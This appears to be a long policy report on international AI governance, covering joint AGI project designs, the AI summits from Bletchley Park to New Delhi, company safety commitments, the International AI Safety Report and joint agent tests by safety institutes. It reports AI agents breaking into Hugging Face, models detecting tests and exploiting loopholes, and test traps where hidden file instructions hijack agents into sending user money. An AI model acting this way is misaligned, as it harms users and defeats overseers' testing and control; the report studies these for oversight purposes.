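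Forethought borrowed much of this from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States and a small group of allies founded Intelsat in 1964 and achieved global coverage by 1969. Intelsat's voting rules were very different from CERN's.

| Body | Who pays | Who votes | How important decisions pass |
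|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Member states | One vote per state | Simple majority |
| Intelsat, 1964 | Members, who earn a return | Votes follow use of the system; the US starts with 60.1 percent and cannot fall below 50.5 | The US plus 12.5 percent of the votes, or 8.5 percent on some matters after 60 days |
| Intelsat, from 1973 | Members, who earn a return | Votes still mostly follow use, but the US has at most 40 percent | The US can no longer decide alone |
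| Forethought's AGI project | Member states and companies that buy shares | States only, by shares; the US has 52 percent | Two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders |

CERN's rule of one vote per member state protects small members, but the United States is unlikely to accept it for a joint AGI laboratory. It kept the Intelsat negotiations away from the UN partly because it expected developing countries to demand one vote each.

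Under Forethought's rules, the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give a model or whether to release its weights, would need the support of six of the nine founders, so any four could block them. The other eight founders would hold 15 percent of the votes between them, which with the American 52 percent makes 67 percent, barely enough for a two-thirds majority. Forethought's examples of major decisions don't include starting a larger training run, so the United States could perhaps order one without its partners' agreement.

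Two technical measures are supposed to stop the United States from taking over. Leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches in the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, which nobody could unlock without two-thirds of the founders. If they worked, these measures would meet two safety requirements, that the weights are protected and that a system can be stopped. But half the computing power would be on American soil, where the government could presumably try to disable the switches, and Forethought is not sure that splitting the weights is feasible.

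Renegotiation might also help the partners in an AI project less than it helped America's allies in Intelsat. The allies accepted American control in 1964 in return for a promise to renegotiate, because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. It did, and the 1973 agreement cut the American vote. Forethought's draft treaty would likewise replace the first arrangement within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. But by then the country with the data centres might need its partners much less than it did at the start.

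### Safety rules inside the project

A jointly owned project can still be run carelessly. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes seven safeguards for a project run by the US government alone. Most would also suit an international one.

Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed ability. An emergency channel would carry urgent warnings. The precedent is an American intelligence system that, in its first year, cut the time for critical messages to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour. Staff could contest a decision anonymously through a representative.

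Any technical employee could immediately halt a training run, much as workers at Toyota can stop a production line. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The project would also stop at fixed checkpoints, including before training and before internal use. To continue, the developers would have to present evidence that the next step was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. Rules like these might have made OpenAI act on the warning it had in May 2026.

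The board would consist of civilian technical experts, and Congress would set its powers. Internal auditors would check whether the safety rules worked, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each checkpoint. A geopolitics division would follow rivals' progress and prepare for crises, such as the theft of a model or an attempt by insiders to seize power. Another team would develop ways to verify international agreements. The last safeguard is a plan to limit the authority of AI that does research and to supervise it more closely as it speeds up the work.

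Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are likely. Some of this would be harder for an international project. Its board would need authority from a treaty, and governments that distrust one another might see an employee's emergency halt as sabotage. But a board appointed by several governments would be harder for one president to overrule.

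### Race, power and inspection

Supporters of a single project say it would let developers slow down without losing to a competitor. A Forethought paper argues that even a few months' pause at the right moment could be hugely valuable. But the project would first speed up AI development by paying for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. The paper's author would accept earlier AGI in exchange for more control over it, which is a good trade only if the members use their lead to slow down.

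The race would also continue if China stayed out. Countries that didn't join but stopped frontier training would get cheap access to the project's models, trade in AI products and a share of the equity. Forethought's proposal reserves 10 percent of the equity for them, with half divided equally among countries and half by population. If every country qualified, China would receive about 1 percent of the total equity. That seems a poor offer to a government that believes it can catch up, although China could buy a larger share by joining.

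Critics say that a new laboratory would be just another competitor, and European leaders' statements are good evidence for this. When President Macron closed the Paris conference in December 2026, he said of the AI race that "we want to win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes EFAI as part of an effort to rely less on American and Chinese providers. Advocates reply that Europe could compete by making AI safer, and *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, makes trustworthy AI the laboratory's core mission. With the computing power now under discussion, EFAI would probably be too small to change the race much either way.

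The worry about power is more serious. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* argues that the first project to build AGI could grow into a world government. It therefore favours a coalition of democracies with a temporary mandate over a single government or company. One could instead conclude that no single project should exist, and Forethought itself lists abuse of power as a disadvantage of such a project compared with well-regulated private companies. The choice depends on whether several companies would stay in competition. If one was about to pull far ahead of the others, a coalition with vetoes would look much safer.

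Some campaigners for red lines object that a laboratory distracts from inspection. They think safety suffers mainly from a lack of enforcement and political will, which more research won't supply. They expect a new public laboratory to trail the companies, and they think a merger of the leading companies might help but is politically unrealistic. They would rather agree on red lines first and then create an inspection agency.

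The Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, proposes both a single joint facility for frontier training and an inspection agency to supervise the release of the resulting models. Only countries that accepted checks on their computing could import large numbers of chips. The plan answers the objection in principle, because a ban on training outside the project does not work unless someone checks compliance. But this means the single project cannot come before inspection, so the campaigners are right about the order.

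A smaller laboratory could help with inspection directly. Hastings-Woodhouse would put verification work in an American national laboratory, outside the secure core of the AGI project, where foreign researchers could take part. Engineers can develop devices for monitoring chips without seeing any company's secret models. Rival governments would also have more reason to trust devices their own engineers had helped design.

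## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

None of these designs can take effect until enough governments agree to it. Since 2023, leaders and ministers have discussed advanced AI at four summits: Bletchley Park in Britain (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). The summits have led to declarations, a few new bodies and some promises from companies, but no treaty.

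### How a summit gets its agenda

Each summit's host chooses its themes. Britain published five objectives two months before its summit, all of them about safety, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Even the last, on AI's benefits, was to show how safe development makes those benefits possible. India organised its summit around seven themes, only one of which was trustworthy AI. The others included skills, science, energy efficiency and economic growth.

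Officials then negotiate a text and finish most of the work before any leader arrives. Before the Paris summit, a working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups spent seven months looking for points of consensus on AI governance, according to *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* by its chairs, Singh and Verdier. Three days before the summit opened, EU governments received the summit statement for adoption, with "a minor update in the title", according to the cover note to the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025).

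The New Delhi summit followed the same pattern. The draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is dated February 10, nine days before the final version, and the two are almost identical. Officials corrected some typing errors and filled in the list of endorsers, for which the draft had the placeholders "A", "B" and "C". At the summit, governments mainly had to decide whether to endorse the text.

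Every endorser has to accept every sentence, so negotiators tend to remove whatever an important government strongly dislikes. Governments that want something more specific can agree on it in a smaller group at the same meeting, sometimes with companies. The summits exclude military AI from the start. A note at the top of the Paris statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), limits its scope to civil uses, in line with the earlier summits.

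### Bletchley Park

About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society came to Bletchley Park. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the EU agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The United States and China endorsed the declaration, and New Zealand joined almost a year later.

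Despite this language, the countries promised only to study the risks together and to develop their own policies, which could differ according to national circumstances. The text sets no deadline, though the countries hoped to meet again in 2024.

Britain also used the summit to launch its AI Safety Institute and to commission a scientific report on frontier AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Both continued after the summit and gave governments more information about frontier models than the declaration did.

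The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) sets out a side agreement on testing. Ten countries, the EU and a group of American and European AI companies agreed that governments should have frontier models tested before and after release, and should share the results with other countries where they safely could. Neither China nor any Chinese company was part of this group.

Four major developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before release, but in late April 2024 Politico reported that three of them had not yet given the British institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The institute was new, and six months was a short time to set up a new kind of test, but Britain also had no legal power to require access.

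The British chair listed eight ambitious topics for later summits. Several participants thought that voluntary promises would eventually have to become law. Others suggested that governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer proves otherwise, perhaps only above certain capability thresholds. Participants also proposed testing models early in training, limiting how often a machine may fail, and requiring an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure.

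Early testing looks especially sensible in hindsight, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had begun to misbehave during training. The next summit addressed capability thresholds. No later summit declaration includes the presumption of danger or the off-switch.

### Seoul

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit and gave it the themes of safety, innovation and inclusivity. It produced separate texts for leaders and ministers, both printed in full in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

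The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration. The countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, the same ten that had made the testing agreement at Bletchley Park. In an annex, the leaders said they wanted to build an international network for AI safety science, which became the network of safety institutes.

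Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day. China took part in the discussions but is not among the signatories listed in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Brazil and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing, while Mexico and New Zealand are new.

This ministerial statement describes the dangers of advanced AI more precisely than any other summit text. Ministers agreed that a model could pose severe risks if it gave non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting around safeguards, or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

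This was probably the most useful plan that any of the four summits adopted, since the leading companies still share no benchmark. But the Paris statement nine months later contains no thresholds and does not mention the plan.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies made their own promises in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Others were France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, the United Arab Emirates' G42 and Technology Innovation Institute, and China's Zhipu, whose open model later helped Hugging Face defend itself against OpenAI's agents.

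Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the Paris summit, less than nine months away. Eight numbered commitments set out what the framework should cover.

| Commitment | What the company promises | How much room it has |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release | It assesses risks before and during training, and considers outside evaluations, only "as appropriate" |
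| II | To set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and check whether a model has crossed them | It chooses the thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate" |
| III | To explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds, including by protecting unreleased weights | There is no minimum level of security |
| IV | To lay down what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy the model | It judges for itself whether its safeguards are good enough |
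| V and VI | To keep improving its methods, and to assign people and resources to the work | "Sufficient" resources can mean almost anything |
| VII | To tell the public how it is carrying out the commitments, and trusted bodies such as its home government more | It can keep back details that would increase risk or disclose too much commercially sensitive information |
| VIII | To explain how outsiders take part in judging its models and its framework | The words "if at all" allow the answer that they don't |

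Commitment IV is the strongest, because it is a promise to stop. The list also covers much of what safety requires in practice: measurement, thresholds, protection of weights and, more weakly, independent access. But it does not require the companies to report serious incidents. They agreed only to "work toward information sharing" and to encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities. They could also change their approach as the science developed, if they explained the change publicly.

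The British government called the commitments a historic first. Computer Weekly also quotes a demand for a firmer agreement that would set red lines for development too dangerous to the public.

### Whether the companies kept their word

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reported twelve published frameworks. Four more companies had joined by then, bringing the total to twenty, so at least eight had missed the deadline.

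The result looks better when measured by how much of the frontier the frameworks covered. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, which built most of the leading American models. It also lists Cohere, G42 and Naver. This is a fairly good record for a voluntary promise with no penalty for breaking it.

The Seoul summit was only partly responsible for these policies. METR notes that companies began publishing them in September 2023, eight months before the summit, and the British government asked for frameworks only from developers that did not already have one. The deadline probably made the most difference to companies outside the small group that started early.

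It is much harder to tell whether companies follow their frameworks, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI's pause over Astra's hacking abilities is roughly what commitment IV requires. But if the company then dismantled the team that made such judgments, as the Financial Times reported, it seems to have stopped honouring commitment VI, unless another team took over the work.

The Hugging Face break-in points to a different weakness in the Seoul commitments, which are firmest about what a company does before it deploys a model. The model mainly responsible for the break-in was for internal use. A company could reasonably claim to have kept most of its commitments while running poorly monitored agents in its own laboratory.

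The governments that announced the commitments also did not set up a body to review the frameworks, so the count comes from a nonprofit. The EU and some American states later wrote similar duties into law, fulfilling one of the ideas postponed at Bletchley Park, but outside the summits.

### Paris

France renamed the "AI Safety Summit" the "AI Action Summit" and chaired the meeting with India. The statement, published in full by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), has six priorities: wider access to AI, openness and trust, innovation without market concentration, better jobs, environmental sustainability, and international coordination. The signatories praised the work at Bletchley Park and Seoul and "noted" the voluntary commitments. The only specific risk they promised to keep addressing was the risk to information integrity.

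The Canadian list of signatories has 58 countries, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* gives the total as 61 countries. China and India signed, but the United States and Britain refused.

The two governments gave very different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" and that American AI had to stay free of ideological bias (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). Vance had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, according to GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). A British spokesman complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security.

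*The Paris AI Summit*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, suggests that this was not Britain's only reason, and that Britain also wanted to stay close to the United States and already preferred lighter regulation than the EU. The British criticism was fair in that the statement is vague about security, but Britain had been content with a vague text when it hosted its own summit.

The American government thought the statement went too far, but some people who worry about catastrophic risk thought it did far too little. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign because it found the text extremely vague, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.

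The Paris summit did create several bodies. Founding members launched a platform and incubator for public-interest AI to help countries with data, computing power, audits and training. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, to be run with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. According to the UN Environment Programme, it also led a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI with France and the International Telecommunication Union. Participants also reaffirmed their commitment to set up the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue. None of these bodies is responsible for testing frontier models or deciding when one is too dangerous.

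### New Delhi

India's AI Impact Summit was the first in the series held in a developing country. It drew hundreds of thousands of participants and representatives of more than 100 countries, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026).

The Indian embassy in Belgrade published the full declaration as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and does not use the words "safety" or "risk". In a short passage on secure and trusted AI, the endorsers agreed that it "remains important" to understand "potential security aspects" better, and they recognised the value of "industry-led voluntary measures".

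The declaration lists several new initiatives, including a charter on spreading AI resources more widely, a collection of successful uses of AI that other countries can copy, and a network of scientific institutions that use AI. The most relevant to safety is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. But in the declaration, governments mostly "take note" of or "recognize" these initiatives, and it gives none of them a budget or staff.

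Companies made new promises here too, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Under one of them, they will work with governments on datasets and benchmarks for testing AI in under-represented languages (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*). Ministers in Seoul had already asked for testing that takes account of different languages and cultures. The commitment should help people find out how well a model works for them, but it does not require any company to hold a model back.

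The United States, Britain, China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran all endorsed this declaration. Michael Kratsios had rejected global governance of AI at the same summit, but the American endorsement is consistent with that position. The declaration does not commit countries to global governance, and it calls for cooperation "while respecting national sovereignty".

Published counts of the endorsers differ because they refer to different days and some count organisations as countries. On February 21, India announced 88 endorsers. IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said these were 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), although the newspaper's headline has 88 countries. The two organisations were the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

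IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91 by February 24. The embassy's list has 89 names because it includes Bangladesh but not the other two. Global Government Forum counts "89 countries and the EU", which fits the later total if it left out the agricultural fund. The most complete figure is therefore 89 countries and two organisations.

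### From catastrophic risk to access and growth

The subject of the summits changed a great deal in a little over two years.

| Text | Endorsers | African countries among them | Gravest danger in the text | What governments said they would do about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | 3 | Catastrophic harm from misuse or from problems of control | Study the risks together and make national policies |
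| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | 3 | Help with chemical or biological weapons; AI that evades human oversight | Work on proposals for thresholds before Paris |
| Paris statement | 58 countries and two organisations | 7 | Damage to information integrity | Keep addressing it |
| New Delhi Declaration | 89 countries and two organisations | 12 | None; only "potential security aspects" | Nothing specific |

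The need for more countries to agree can explain only part of why the texts became weaker. Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, all except Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the New Delhi one. The United States and China had both accepted the word "catastrophic" in 2023, and there is no sign that Fiji or Bhutan would have refused it in 2026. The hosts' interests and the new American government's hostility to safety talks seem to have mattered more than the number of endorsers.

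Some people conclude that other subjects crowded safety out. The best evidence is the plan for thresholds, a specific task that 27 governments had agreed to work on and the next host's text did not follow up. The timing was also poor, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face five months after *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* welcomed New Delhi's move away from "theoretical hazards".

Others reply that the earlier agenda had left out most of the world. At the Paris summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that power over AI "sits in the hands of a few" and that most developing countries were "out in the cold", according to the United Nations. The membership of the first two summits supports this complaint, since only three African governments endorsed each of the two more widely signed texts, and no country from Africa or Latin America signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul.

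According to the British chair's summary, participants already recognised that developing countries might lack the technology to build AI but would still feel its effects. Britain and its partners announced £80 million for AI projects in Africa, but equity came last among the eight matters left for later summits.

This second view gives good reasons to widen the agenda, but it doesn't explain why safety had to take up less of it. In Seoul, ministers had covered thresholds, support for industry and the needs of developing countries in one statement. Poorer countries also have their own interest in safety, since an attack by AI agents can reach them even if they have no AI industry. In November 2026 Barbados hosted a special summit on AI safety, which Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* describes.

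The countries that wanted access did not get much either, so the loss for safety did not obviously help development. India's charter is non-binding and has no funding of its own. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the summit attracted a lot of investment but few binding commitments, and that some who had hoped for a real shift in AI governance left with mixed feelings.

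### Plans for Geneva in 2027

The next summit will take place in Geneva on June 21 and 22, 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities: using AI to bring prosperity and progress to everyone, and making its use trustworthy, responsible and safe. A series of preparatory meetings called "Road to Geneva" will let governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups contribute.

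Fabiola Gianotti, who led CERN from 2016 to 2025, is coordinating the preparations. The main event should cost about 6 million Swiss francs. Sponsors may contribute but will not influence the agenda or the political results, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

Swiss politicians disagree about how ambitious the host should be. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, wants to present Switzerland as a place for research and innovation and to keep regulation minimal. In October 2026, members of all six parliamentary groups asked the government to put global risks at the centre of the summit and to work towards results that others can verify, as Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen* reports.

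By November 13 the government had rejected a separate motion calling for international rules on severe AI risks, though it shared some of the concerns behind it, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). But on November 19 it said it was willing to accept the cross-party motions, which would require it to seek internationally agreed minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models and to support a network for independent evaluation and verification. It gave no reasons, according to cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*. The National Council, the lower house of parliament, still has to vote.

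Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament who supports the motions, has the most specific ideas. In Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt*, he proposes that Switzerland's national test institute for cybersecurity become an independent laboratory for AI models, with internationally recognized results. Countries would negotiate rules for the most dangerous AI in Geneva, as they do for large banks in Basel.

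If parliament passes the motions, Switzerland will have to argue for minimum standards, but it cannot make other governments accept them. The United States has objected to much weaker texts. A side agreement among willing countries, like the one on testing at Bletchley Park, looks more achievable than a strong declaration that everyone endorses. Switzerland is inviting mainly ministers instead of heads of government, but this need not be an obstacle. Trager's standards body, for example, would need only a ministerial declaration to begin.

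The United Arab Emirates will hold the 2028 summit, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026), so follow-up to the Geneva summit would depend on another host. If countries in Geneva agree to prepare standards over the following year, they would be wise to give the work to a body with its own staff, because the ministers in Seoul left their thresholds to the next summit, which produced none.

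## The International AI Safety Report and the network of testing institutes

Two projects from the first summits have their own staff and have continued through every change of summit host. The International AI Safety Report gathers the scientific evidence on frontier models for governments, and a network of national safety institutes works on how to test those models.

### Who writes the report

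Bengio's report, commissioned at Bletchley Park, first came out in full in January 2025. A shorter update that November, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covered technical safeguards and risk management. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), followed in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

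More than 30 writers from universities, think tanks and research groups have full control of the text of the International AI Safety Report. Governments take part through an advisory panel, with members nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A combined draft then goes to the panel, to a group of senior scientists, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers decide which comments to accept, so a government cannot remove a sentence it objects to. By contrast, governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line.

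This makes the report more independent than a summit declaration, but it also means that no government has to stand by the findings. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, or even of Bengio. The published account of the process includes no rule for choosing the writers.

The report also does not describe a formal scale for grading evidence or a procedure for recording dissent. The writers instead explain in words how good the evidence is. For example, they call it robust for harms from AI-generated media, but say that for risks from future abilities it rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They also mention some disagreements, such as the one among economists about whether new jobs will make up for lost ones. Readers can see that experts disagree, but they can't tell whether a particular nominee, such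 as China's, objected to a particular finding.

The report makes no policy recommendations. Its stated purpose is to inform policymakers, and the advisory panel endorses no regulatory approach. Another reason is probably that nominees from China, the EU, India and Saudi Arabia could hardly have agreed on what governments should do. Ho and colleagues had doubted in 2023 that a commission of experts could produce agreement, and leaving out policy avoids much of that difficulty. But a government will not find out from the report when a model is too dangerous to release. Outside the report, Bengio joined about 400 other scientists in October 2026 in calling for an international body to oversee containment standards and incident reporting, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

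The 29 countries that nominated a panel member include China but not the United States, although many American academics worked on the report. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

Support for the report does not always affect what a government does next. In one of the report's forewords, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, described capability thresholds as a practical way to reduce serious failures. The declaration that India's summit adopted the same month contains no thresholds.

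### What the 2026 edition found

The second edition leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which the first covered, to focus on risks that arise at the frontier of AI's abilities.

Its most important finding for governments is that testing before release became harder in 2025. Models more often detected that they were being tested and found loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", in which test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

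Safeguards had improved, but people could still get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. The International AI Safety Report therefore favours several layers of protection, so that one can catch what another misses. Layering protections is harder with openly published models, because people can run them where nobody monitors their use.

The report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. It concluded that systems at the time lacked the abilities for this, though they were improving in relevant ways, such as working autonomously. The Hugging Face break-in five months later does not strictly contradict the report, since OpenAI could still shut the agents down, but it makes that conclusion look less reassuring than it did in February.

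The report covers only evidence published before December 2025, and parts of it are now out of date. It says AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, which greatly understates what they could do by late 2026. Its warnings about testing have held up much better, because they concern a weakness in the method and don't depend on how capable the latest model is. A yearly report seems well suited to explaining such problems, but it is too slow to tell a government whether a newly released model is dangerous.

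### The institutes and their new name

The safety institutes test current models. Ten of them launched a network in San Francisco on November 21, 2024. The members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China and India are not members.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its new coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change to a sharper focus on the science of measurement and presents public trust as a way to speed up AI adoption.

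The network's new name omits the word "safety", which fits a wider trend. The Trump administration had already renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes this turn away from safety. Britain's institute had replaced "Safety" with "Security". The network's new name may have made it easier for the United States to stay. The Americans did not take part in the network's joint test in July 2025, but in February 2026 they helped to publicise, in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, a list of testing practices on which the members agreed.

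If so, the network narrowed its purpose in exchange. In its *Mission Statement* (2024), the International Network of AI Safety Institutes set out to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and to suggest ways of reducing them. The newer texts are mostly about how to measure well.

The 2025 announcement mentions no common budget, so the network depends on what each government spends on its own institute, which varies widely. Britain has the best-funded government agency that regularly tests powerful models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Kenya's institute has permanent staff and a multi-year mandate but, on the public record, no dedicated computing power.

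The network also has no legal power. Its members described themselves in 2024 as "technical organisations", and they cannot order a company to hand over a model or delay a release. The main exception is the EU's AI Office, which can use the Commission's new powers under the AI Act, but only for EU purposes. Other institutes might learn some of the results through the confidential exchanges the Act allows.

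### Three joint tests

The network has published three joint testing exercises. The United States, Britain and Singapore led the first, a pilot, in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, covered cybersecurity and chatbots in several languages, and the third, in July 2025, covered AI agents. The institutes were more interested in learning how to test together than in the scores.

For the multilingual part of the second exercise, Vij, Chua and colleagues (*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2026) had up to 699 English prompts translated into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime, and "jailbreaks" (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). Singapore ran them all on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2.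 Another AI model then judged whether each answer was safe and relevant, and speakers of each language checked its judgments.

The third exercise tested how models behaved when given tools, such as simulated email and banking. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the one on hacking. In Singapore's part, some tasks openly asked for something harmful, while others were innocent requests with a trap, such as a file containing hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger.

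| Test | Models | Tasks | Main result | How often AI judges and people disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots in ten languages | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Up to 699 prompts per language | On average, 85.1 percent of one model's answers and 73.7 percent of the other's were acceptable | Up to 18.9 percent of cases, in Japanese |
| Agents in nine languages | One closed and one open model, both unnamed | 156 per language | On average, the models passed 46 and 23 percent of tasks | 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on judge and language |
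| Hacking by agents | Two unnamed open models | 119 exercises, normally with ten attempts each | Success depended most on which set of exercises the agents faced | People did not re-mark the scores |

The chatbots' safeguards were usually somewhat weaker in other languages than in English, especially against jailbreaks. But on privacy, one model gave acceptable answers about 14 percentage points less often in English than in its best language.

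The agents scored much lower than the chatbots, although the tests used different models and tasks, so the scores are not directly comparable. The agents' best overall result in any language was about 57 percent. An agent could fail by behaving dangerously, but also by refusing an innocent request or being unable to work its tools. In English, about 30 percent of innocent tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out.

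An agent can also look safe because it lacks skill. Both models were harder to hijack with hidden instructions in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that studied this thinks that was because the models were worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expects them to become less safe as their Farsi improves.

### Why the results are hard to compare

A regulator might want to know whether a model is less safe in Farsi than in English. In tests by Seah and colleagues, the stronger agent passed 57.1 percent of its tasks in English and 47.4 percent in Farsi, a gap of 9.7 points. With 156 tasks in each language, two independent samples can differ by about 11 points through chance alone (at the usual 95 percent level). Using the same tasks in both languages narrows that margin somewhat, but they ran each combination of model and language only once.

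In the hacking tests, each model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in about half the exercises in the easier set, so the result of a single run could have been misleading. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, which suggests that five runs would have been worthwhile in the other tests too.

Test settings also matter, but less than the institutes expected. Removing one tool or rewording the instructions made no clear difference. One model did worse when the testers raised its "temperature", which controls how random its output is, while the other hardly changed. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. More capable agents might make better use of the extra text, so the lower limit could hide what later agents can do.

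AI judges are a bigger problem. They tended to be more lenient than people. In the chatbot test, they often accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful advice. When judging agents, they were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A government that relied only on AI judges could conclude that a model was safe in Hindi when the judges had missed its failures.

Even a perfectly translated test may not measure the same thing everywhere. The Canadian team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some prompts meant to be malicious no longer worked as tests. To test agents, the institutes also had to translate parts of the software tools, and small mismatches between a task and its tools sometimes made the tools fail.

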